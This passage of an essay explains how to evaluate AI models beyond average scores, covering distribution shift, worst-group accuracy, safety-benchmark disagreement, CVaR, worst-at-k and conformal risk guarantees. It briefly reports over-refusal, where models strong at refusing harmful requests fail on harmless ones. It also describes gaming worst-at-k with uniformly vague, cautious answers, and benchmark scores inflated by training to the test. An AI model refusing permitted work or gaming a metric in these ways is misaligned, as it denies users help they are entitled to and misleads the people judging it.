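Some of the best evidence comes from image models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on pictures from the same source as its training data and on pictures from a different source, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For most changes of source, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the different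 source that the line accounts for.

| Original test | New test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A rebuilt version of the test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt version of the test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |

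The satellite result is especially encouraging because average accuracy on old images predicted accuracy in whichever region a model handled worst. Changing a model's size, settings or training time usually moved it along the line relating the two accuracies.

The lines are much straighter after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

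Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation. Suppose the data forms two bell-shaped clouds, one for each answer, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. The new source changes the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and also moves them in a random direction. Then:

probit of new accuracy ≈ (α / γ) × probit of old accuracy

If α/γ is 0.7, models that scored 90%, 95% and 99% on the old data will score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new data. The random movement hardly matters when the data has many dimensions, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with any particular model's weakness. An attacker who knows the models can choose a direction that lines up with a model's weakness, and the straight line may disappear.

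It also disappeared in some tests without an attacker. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged in accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered R² to 0.44. When the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs, R² was 0.93, consistent with the simplified explanation.

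The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on the new data. A hospital therefore can't assume the relationship holds for its own patients until it has tested a few models on them.

### Why the line sometimes bends

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied how accuracy for a minority group changes as models become more accurate for the majority. They trained 500 models on each of several image datasets and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The points followed a curve that the researchers call a "moon shape". On part of the curve, models that were more accurate for the majority were consistently less accurate for the minority.

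Spurious correlations, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, were an important cause of the bend in the curve. In a controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues, models had to separate things that fly (birds and planes) from things that stay on land (horses and cars). The misleading clue was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. They changed only how closely this clue matched the answer, keeping the number of pictures, the size of each class and the numbers of vehicles and animals fixed. The curve bent more as the match became closer. In datasets without a strong misleading clue, the relationship was linear after a probit transform.

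This makes sense if some models rely on the clue more than others. Suppose the clue is right for the majority group, which makes up 90% of the pictures. If a model starts relying on the clue, its accuracy might rise from 90% to 95% on the majority and fall from 70% to 40% on the minority. Its average would still rise, from 88% to 89.5%. A model that instead learns to recognise the object itself can improve on both groups.

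### Giving every group the same weight

Adjusted accuracy follows the worst group more closely than an ordinary average does. It is the mean of the groups' accuracies, so every group counts equally, whatever its size. If adjusted accuracy over four groups is 97%, the four error rates add up to 12 points, so the worst group's accuracy can't be below 88%. An ordinary average can stay high even when accuracy in a small group is very low.

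In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose with adjusted accuracy and with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each class, such as "ill" and "healthy". But worst-case precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class.

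One of these measures can rise while another falls. In a made-up example, a program reads X-rays from two groups, 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, at two settings.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 | 85 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 20 | 135 |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 85% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 79% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
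| Worst-case precision | 75% | 39% |

The sensitive setting catches more ill patients, but most of the people it flags are healthy. Adjusted accuracy would be a good guide for a hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing illness, but a poor one for a hospital with few doctors to check the flagged scans.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to decide when to stop training if nobody has labelled the groups. Choosing by overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 10.2 points below what the best possible stopping point gave. The gap was 3.4 points when choosing by balanced accuracy and 2.4 when choosing by accuracy on the worst class. For overall accuracy, the gap ranged from 0.9 points on a set of photographs with swapped backgrounds to 30.9 on a set of chest X-rays in which about 90% of the images had the same label.

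An average can also be easier to improve than a minimum. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which groups a developer should collect more training data from. They calculated which change in the data mix would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. They preferred adjusted accuracy to worst-group accuracy, which is harder to use in this calculation because it changes abruptly when a different group becomes the worst.

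Following this advice also helped the worst group. After 15 rounds of adding data, it gave higher worst-group accuracy than moving straight towards equal group sizes in all 12 comparisons, which covered four datasets with three starting mixes each. On one version of Waterbirds, it reached 84.2%, compared with 79.7% for moving straight towards equal sizes. Aiming directly at worst-group accuracy gave practically the same result, 84.3%. However, Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes for which they expected a large advantage, and they have no general proof that raising adjusted accuracy helps the worst group.

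### One factor behind most capability scores

Language models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Researchers measure this by looking for a general factor, one number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. This is good support for using a capability index to compare models' general ability.

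Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even higher figure, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40% to 60%. But the 90% and the 75% are not directly comparable, because Krakauer used principal component analysis. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, this method treats all variation as shared between tests, even measurement error and variation specific to one benchmark. Krakauer also notes that mixing old and new models strengthens the correlations, because old models do badly on every test and new ones do well.

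The general factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. Reasoning models arrived in the later period, and they may have improved more at mathematics than at recalling facts. But the later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

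### Safety scores agree much less

If safety measures followed the same factor, buyers could choose the most capable model and expect it to be the safest. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. It treated this as a problem because a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

More recent results are mixed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Rankings from knowledge and reasoning tests were about as similar as rankings from tests of the same ability. But rankings from two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often had a correlation near or below zero. Ethics scores rose with capability, while scores on benchmarks for privacy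 and unsafe behaviour were strongly negatively correlated with it.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since safety covers many different things. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, so an average of the two scores could hide both problems. But some tests may mainly measure something other than what their label says. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models, yet its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

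*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents. Of 18 models from 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-8B scored safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it scored worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of other agents' actions. A weak agent may look safe on AgentHarm partly because it can't finish the harmful task. A company that used either score as a general measure of safety could therefore choose the wrong model for its purpose.

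### From many models to one decision

An average score that correlates strongly with real performance across many models may still not help someone choose among the best few. Suppose real performance equals the average score plus an unpredictable difference with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between score and performance is 0.95. Among a few leading models whose averages have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, it is 0.29. The typical error is the same in both cases, but the leading models' averages are too close together, compared with that error, to rank the models reliably.

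Comparing only a few models can also produce correlations that aren't real. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 with recognising harmless behaviour, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

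A correlation can also break down when developers start training for the score. Test scores and usefulness at work may rise together because both depend on reasoning, but training a model on thousands of questions written to resemble the test can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Krakauer points out that AI companies optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence tests don't have, but does not measure how much this inflates the scores.

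Finally, a score can rank models perfectly without showing which are good enough. Suppose each of two hospitals will use a model only if it is right on at least 90% of that hospital's cases.

| Model | Public benchmark | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| Q | 92% | 87% | 78% |
| R | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| S | 96% | 94% | 86% |

The benchmark ranks the models correctly for both hospitals, but the first hospital can use R or S, while the second should reject all four. Each hospital could test two or three models on its own cases and use the results to estimate the accuracy of the others. This works well for models far from the cut-off, but less well for those near it. If a model's estimated accuracy is 91%, with a typical error of 3 points, there is about a 37% chance that its true accuracy is below 90%.

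### When an average is enough

An average is enough to make a decision when five conditions hold. Postal services usually meet all five when they use machines to read addresses and sort ordinary letters.

- **Costs add up.** Each misread letter costs the same amount to redirect, say 30 cents. If some mistakes cost more than others, the service can use the average cost per letter instead of accuracy.
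- **Errors are numerous and small.** A machine that reads a million letters a day with 98% accuracy makes about 20,000 mistakes, which cost $6,000. No single mistake makes much difference to the total.
- **The mix stays stable.** Next month's letters will look much like this month's, so a random sample of recent letters is a fair test.
- **Nobody is attacking the system.** Few people gain anything by making the machine misread an address.
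- **No cut-off is close.** If the service would replace the machine only when accuracy fell below 90%, ordinary variation around 98% would never trigger that decision.

The average can predict the total cost even if the errors aren't independent. If they are independent, the daily cost has a standard deviation of about $42. If the machine instead misreads letters in blocks of 1,000, because some companies use a typeface it can't read, the standard deviation rises to about $1,300 a day. But over 300 delivery days, the standard deviation of the total cost is only about 1.3% of that total. In either case, a machine with 99% accuracy would save about $3,000 a day on average.

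The average could be enough for some uses of language models too, such as drafting descriptions for a photo archive when an editor corrects every draft, because what matters there is mostly the total time spent on corrections. Rare, very bad drafts could still matter, although Zhou's comparison of four models found no reliable extra information in the shape of the tail.

The same postal machine can fail these conditions when it handles different mail. A birthday card that arrives a day late causes little harm, but a postal vote that misses the deadline may not count. If the machine also misreads one community's handwriting more often, most of the lost votes could come from that community while average accuracy stays at 98%.

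## Choosing a measure that fits the decision

A postal service can budget for misread letters using average accuracy alone, but it needs a separate error rate for postal votes in each community. The table lists common kinds of outcome and the measures that fit them.

| What decides the outcome | Measure to ask for |
|---|---|
| The total over many small results | Average score, or expected cost if some errors cost more |
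| Whether results pass a cut-off | Share of results past the cut-off, or a quantile |
| Whether every attempt succeeds | pass^k |
| How one group fares | Worst-group accuracy |
| How bad the worst results are | CVaR or worst-at-k |
| Whether a rare disaster happens | Upper limit on the failure rate |
| Whether an attacker gets through | Attack success rate within a stated budget |

The choice of measure matters even for the best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

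### The worst tenth of twenty scores

Let F(x) be the share of results at or below x. Then:

Q(p) = the lowest x for which F(x) is at least p

CVaR(a) = (1/a) × the integral of Q(p) from p = 0 to p = a

Q(p) is a quantile, and CVaR(a) is the average result within the worst share a. (Papers that measure losses instead of scores often count from the other end, so their "0.9-CVaR" is the average of the worst tenth.)

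These twenty scores average 75: 12, 35, 58, 64, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80, 81, 82, 84, 85, 86, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98.

| Share | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 35 | 23.5 |
| 20% | 64 | 42.25 |
| 50% | 80 | 61.9 |
| 100% | 98 | 75 |

The worst tenth consists of two scores, 12 and 35, which average 23.5. If the share isn't a whole number of scores, only part of the last one counts. The worst 12% is 2.4 scores, so its average is (12 + 35 + 0.4 × 58) / 2.4, or 29.25.

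A quantile does not reflect how bad the results beyond it are. If the lowest score were 0 instead of 12, the 10% quantile would still be 35, but the CVaR would fall to 17.5.

CVaR adds no information beyond the average score when each answer is marked only right or wrong. If a model is wrong on a share e of items, its CVaR, the average score on its worst share a of items, is 1 − e/a (or zero if e is larger than a), where e is one minus the average score. CVaR is useful only with graded scores, costs, or each item's success rate over repeated runs.

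When scores are graded, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran eight models ten times on each of five agent tasks and scored the results from 0 to 1. Two of the models had almost the same average score.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Reliability at a cut-off of 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

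GPT-5 suits someone who needs a score of at least 0.9 and can discard lower results, while Haiku suits someone who has to use whatever result they get. These differences could be partly chance, since each model had only 50 runs, and a fifth of that is ten. Claude Fable 5 led all eight models on both the average and the worst case, so a buyer who could afford it would not have to choose between the two.

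### The worst of several answers

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, which OpenAI wrote with 262 doctors. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers. Besides the average score, OpenAI measures worst-at-k. It samples k answers to the same conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all conversations.

If a model's four answers to one conversation score 90, 80, 80 and 30, worst-at-1 is their mean, 70. Three of the six possible pairs have a minimum of 30 and the other three have a minimum of 80, so worst-at-2, the mean of these minimums, is 55. Worst-at-3 is 42.5 and worst-at-4 is 30.

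Worst-at-k reveals failures that happen on only some tries at a conversation, but not those that happen every time. If a model scores 30 on every try at a tenth of conversations and 100 on every try at the rest, its worst-at-k is 93 for every k, the same as its average. Its CVaR for the worst tenth, however, is 30.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, o3 averaged 0.60 at the benchmark's launch in 2025, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, which would reduce a score of 0.60 to 0.40. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same worst-case measure to six models, with ten answers to each of 60 cases. The top model overall in that benchmark came from the lead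 author's own company.

When answers are either right or wrong, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k. *CARM* (2026) reports that the worst-at-k score of a version of the small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 70.4% with one try to 55.3% with four and 44.4% with sixteen. It also warns that worst-at-k does not measure resistance to attackers, because the model answers the same unaltered question each time.

OpenAI's more recent health reports emphasise other figures. For GPT-5, OpenAI published error rates on urgent, high-stakes HealthBench conversations, a good measure for someone worried about emergencies. The rates were 0.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 3.4% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a combined score over several health tests but no worst-at-k score. It also reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell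 by 71% in two months, which is hard to use without the starting rate. If 1% of responses had a flagged problem before, 0.29% would have one now, or 2.9 million in every billion.

### Ranking models by their whole distribution

Choosing one level, such as the worst tenth, is somewhat arbitrary. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, compare models at every level at once, using an idea from economics called stochastic dominance:

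- Model X dominates model Y in the first order if every quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose X.
- X dominates Y in the second order if the CVaR of X is at least as high at every share from 0 to 100%. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should then choose X.

The two models that wrote legal summaries in the first section show the difference between first-order and second-order dominance. One scored 80 nine times and 10 once, and the other scored 73 every time. Neither has first-order dominance, because the uneven model has the higher median but the lower 10% quantile. The even model does have second-order dominance. Its CVaR is 73 for any share of its worst summaries, while the uneven model's rises from 10 for the worst tenth to 66 for the worst half and reaches 73 only when all ten summaries are counted.

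Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is a popular shortcut, but it can lower a model's result for doing well on some answers. A model that scores 50 on nine answers in ten and 100 on the tenth has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, so its result is 40. A model that always scores 50 has a result of 50, although it never does better than the first model.

The curves of two real models often cross, in which case neither model dominates. For each pair of models, Nitsure and colleagues measure how much of the squared gap between the curves goes against each model. They average this over all of a model's opponents and rank the models from the lowest average to the highest. They tested the method on 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, with eight automatic scores for each answer combined into one. The table compares this ranking with one based on mean win rate, a common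 leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. The last column applies second-order dominance to ChatGPT's judgements of the answers.

| Model | Mean win rate | Second-order dominance | ChatGPT's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| ChatGLM | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Flan-T5 | 6th | 12th | 11th |
| StableLM | 8th | 11th | 12th |
| MPT-7B | 12th | 10th | 10th |

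Flan-T5 ranked in the middle by win rate but last by second-order dominance, because a win rate ignores how badly a model loses. ChatGPT's judgements support Flan-T5's drop but not ChatGLM's rise to second place. They also aren't a neutral check, because Nitsure and colleagues ranked them by second-order dominance too. In a separate test of toxic language, first-order and second-order dominance gave mostly the same rankings, so the extra work doesn't always change which model is chosen.

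### Guarantees instead of descriptions

All of these figures describe past tests, but a hospital might want a guarantee about its next patients. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides one by adjusting how a model is used until its expected loss is below a chosen limit.

Suppose a hospital lets a model answer patients' questions, but sends questions with a high risk score to a doctor. It wants the model to give a dangerous answer to at most 1% of all patients.

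1. Collect 999 past questions and check the model's answer to each.
2. For each possible threshold on the risk score, count the dangerous answers among the questions the model would keep.
3. Add one to the count, as if the next patient's answer were dangerous, and divide by 1,000.
4. Use the threshold that sends the fewest questions to a doctor while keeping this figure at or below 1%. That allows nine dangerous answers among the 999.

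The general rule is (n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of past cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. The rule applies only if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. With fewer than 99 past questions, the hospital could not let the model answer anything, because B is 1 and 1 / (n + 1) would exceed the 1% limit even if the average loss were zero.

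The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the next one is equally likely, so the next patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If the hospital could include that patient's question when it set the threshold, at most 1% of the 1,000 answers would be dangerous, and the next patient's chance of getting a dangerous answer would be at most 1%. The hospital doesn't have that question yet, so it assumes the worst about it. This makes the real threshold at least as strict, so the 1% limit still holds.

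The hospital can also limit the share of answers whose harm exceeds some level by counting each such answer as a loss of 1 and every other answer as 0. But the limit applies to the average over all patients, so a small group could still have a 6% rate of these answers if the rate for everyone else is low enough.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, extend guarantees to CVaR and other measures based on quantiles.

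1. Sort the losses from n past cases.
2. For each loss, calculate the smallest share of future cases that could plausibly be at or below it, so that all of these limits hold together with, say, 95% confidence.
3. Build the most pessimistic distribution that fits these limits.
4. Read the mean, a quantile or the CVaR off that distribution. With 95% confidence, the true values are no worse.

The third step can greatly overestimate the risk. A simple version of the method lowers every share by √(ln 20 / 2n), or 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases, and assigns the worst possible loss to that share of cases. If every answer in the worst tenth of a test had a loss of 30 out of 100, the guaranteed upper limit on CVaR would be 57 with 1,000 cases and 33 with 100,000. Snell and colleagues use limits that are tighter in the tail, but *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) argues that their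 approach still tends to overestimate the risk.

Exchangeability fails if the patients, the questions or the model change. *Conformal Risk Control* gives a limit on how far the rate of dangerous answers can then rise, based on how much the new cases differ from the sample, but the limit is useful only if someone knows the size of that difference. If 5% of next year's questions are unlike any in the sample, and the model answers all of them dangerously, the rate could reach 5.95% (0.95 × 1% + 5%) despite the 1% guarantee. The hospital can recalibrate on recent cases, but by then some patients will have received dangerous answers. The guarantee offers little protection against attackers, because they choose questions unlike those in the sample.

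### Three models with the same average

Alder, Birch and Cedar are hypothetical models that prepare tax filings. Each gets 90% of filings right. Four fifths of the filings are in a country's main language and one fifth are in a minority language.

- Alder makes random mistakes, equally often in both languages. Each costs $100 to put right.
- Birch always fails the same clients and never fails the others. It gets 97% right in the main language and 62% in the minority language, and each mistake costs $200.
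- Cedar makes random mistakes, with 93% right in the main language and 78% in the minority language. Of its mistakes, 99% cost $10 and 1% cost $5,000.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 66% | 90% | 67% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 90% | 62% | 78% |
| CVaR of cost, costliest 1% of filings | $100 | $200 | $509 |
| Expected cost per filing | $10 | $20 | $5.99 |

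An accountancy firm that prepares 100,000 filings a year should choose Cedar. It would pay about $599,000 a year for mistakes, compared with $1 million for Alder and $2 million for Birch. About a hundred of Cedar's mistakes would cost $5,000 each, but the firm can budget for them.

A self-employed accountant with 50 clients might prefer Alder. Its mistakes would cost about $500 a year, compared with $300 for Cedar, but Cedar has a 5% chance of making at least one $5,000 mistake. The extra $200 works like an insurance premium. A public tax office that must serve both languages equally well should also choose Alder.

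Birch suits a payroll company that files the same return for each client every quarter and loses a client if any of the four returns is wrong. The company would keep 90% of its clients with Birch and about two thirds with either of the other models. It could also test Birch once on each client's return and prepare by hand the returns that Birch gets wrong.

Alder beats Birch on cost by first-order stochastic dominance, because its mistakes are as frequent and half as expensive. Neither Alder nor Cedar dominates the other, so a buyer choosing between them has to decide how much a rare large loss matters.

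### What these measures cost

Tail measures use less of the data, so they need bigger tests. If results follow a bell curve, estimating the average of the worst tenth as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many answers, and estimating the average of the worst hundredth takes about 21 times as many. Distributions with fatter tails need even more. In a test of 1,000 filings, there is a 37% chance that Cedar would make no $5,000 mistakes. It would then seem to have the best CVaR as well as the lowest cost.

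Even large tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the worst cases. Zhou compared models' toxicity on 30,000 prompts each and showed that three pairs had practically the same average. For two of those pairs, the margins of error were too wide to show the same for the worst tenth, even though Zhou allowed a difference twice as large.

Tail measures are also more sensitive to marking mistakes, because wrongly marked answers tend to be among the lowest scores. If the answer that scored 12 in the list of twenty deserved 92, correcting it would raise the average by 4 points and the CVaR for the worst tenth by 23. When *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split up marking criteria on HealthBench Professional that bundled several requirements together, average scores fell by about 1 to 3 points, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. A ranking by worst answers would probably be less stable,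 so someone should read the lowest-scoring answers before relying on their scores.

As with the choice of groups, a developer can choose the number of attempts or the size of the tail to make a model look better. The safest course is to fix both before the test and report results for a few alternatives as well. The ranking of GPT-5 and Haiku reversed depending on whether the measure was a cut-off or the worst fifth, so a report with only one of those measures would mislead some readers.

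Developers will optimize for any measure they compete on. A model can improve its worst-at-k score by giving the same vague, cautious answer every time. It can also improve its worst-group accuracy while doing worse for every other group. Publishing the average alongside the tail measure makes both problems easier to see.

### Does protecting the worst case harm everyone else?

Critics of worst-case measures object that improving the worst cases can mean giving most users worse answers to help a few. If a developer replaced the twenty answers in the list with cautious ones that all score 60, the CVaR for the worst tenth would rise from 23.5 to 60. But 17 of the 20 users would get a worse answer, and the average would fall from 75 to 60.

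Whether that is a good trade depends on what a low score means. Slightly clearer answers for 17 other people make up for the score of 12 if it reflects a clumsy poem, but not if it reflects a missed heart attack. A buyer can make the trade explicit by giving the CVaR a weight of w and the average a weight of 1 − w. The cautious answers then score higher only if w is above 29%.

The sacrifice is often much smaller in practice. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the worst groups gained far more than the average lost. There is no sacrifice when one model has second-order dominance over another. The dominant model's CVaR is at least as high at every level, and the CVaR at 100% is the mean, so its average can't be lower.

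The objection is much stronger against ranking models by their single worst result than against setting a minimum standard. A buyer can rule out every model whose worst tenth of results or worst-scoring group falls below an acceptable level, then choose the model with the highest average among the rest. If no model qualifies, sending the hard cases to a person may do less harm than making every answer more cautious.

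### What a report should state

To judge an outcome that depends on a threshold or a worst case, readers need:

- The result for every item, with its group and severity labels. A developer that wants to keep its questions secret can publish the marks without them.
- Several runs of each item. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collected 50 answers per item from the small model Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. Its decisions about which items needed review agreed 90% to 98% of the time when it used 15 answers instead of 20.
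- The number of items in each group, with a margin of error for each score.
- How harmful the failures were, and who decided.
- The attacker's budget behind each attack success rate.
- An upper limit on the failure rate, the number of independent tests behind it, and the kind of requests it covers.

Recent evaluations vary in how much they report beyond an average score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave the success rate of prompt injections after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so readers can choose the figure that matches how many attempts they expect from an attacker. OpenAI's figures for urgent health conversations separate serious failures from the rest. The version of HealthBench in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, calculates a margin of error by default but not a breakdown by theme, so testers who keep the default settings get only the overall score and its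 margin of error.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a useful warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Such a warning would be easier to act on if it included an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated by the rule of three.
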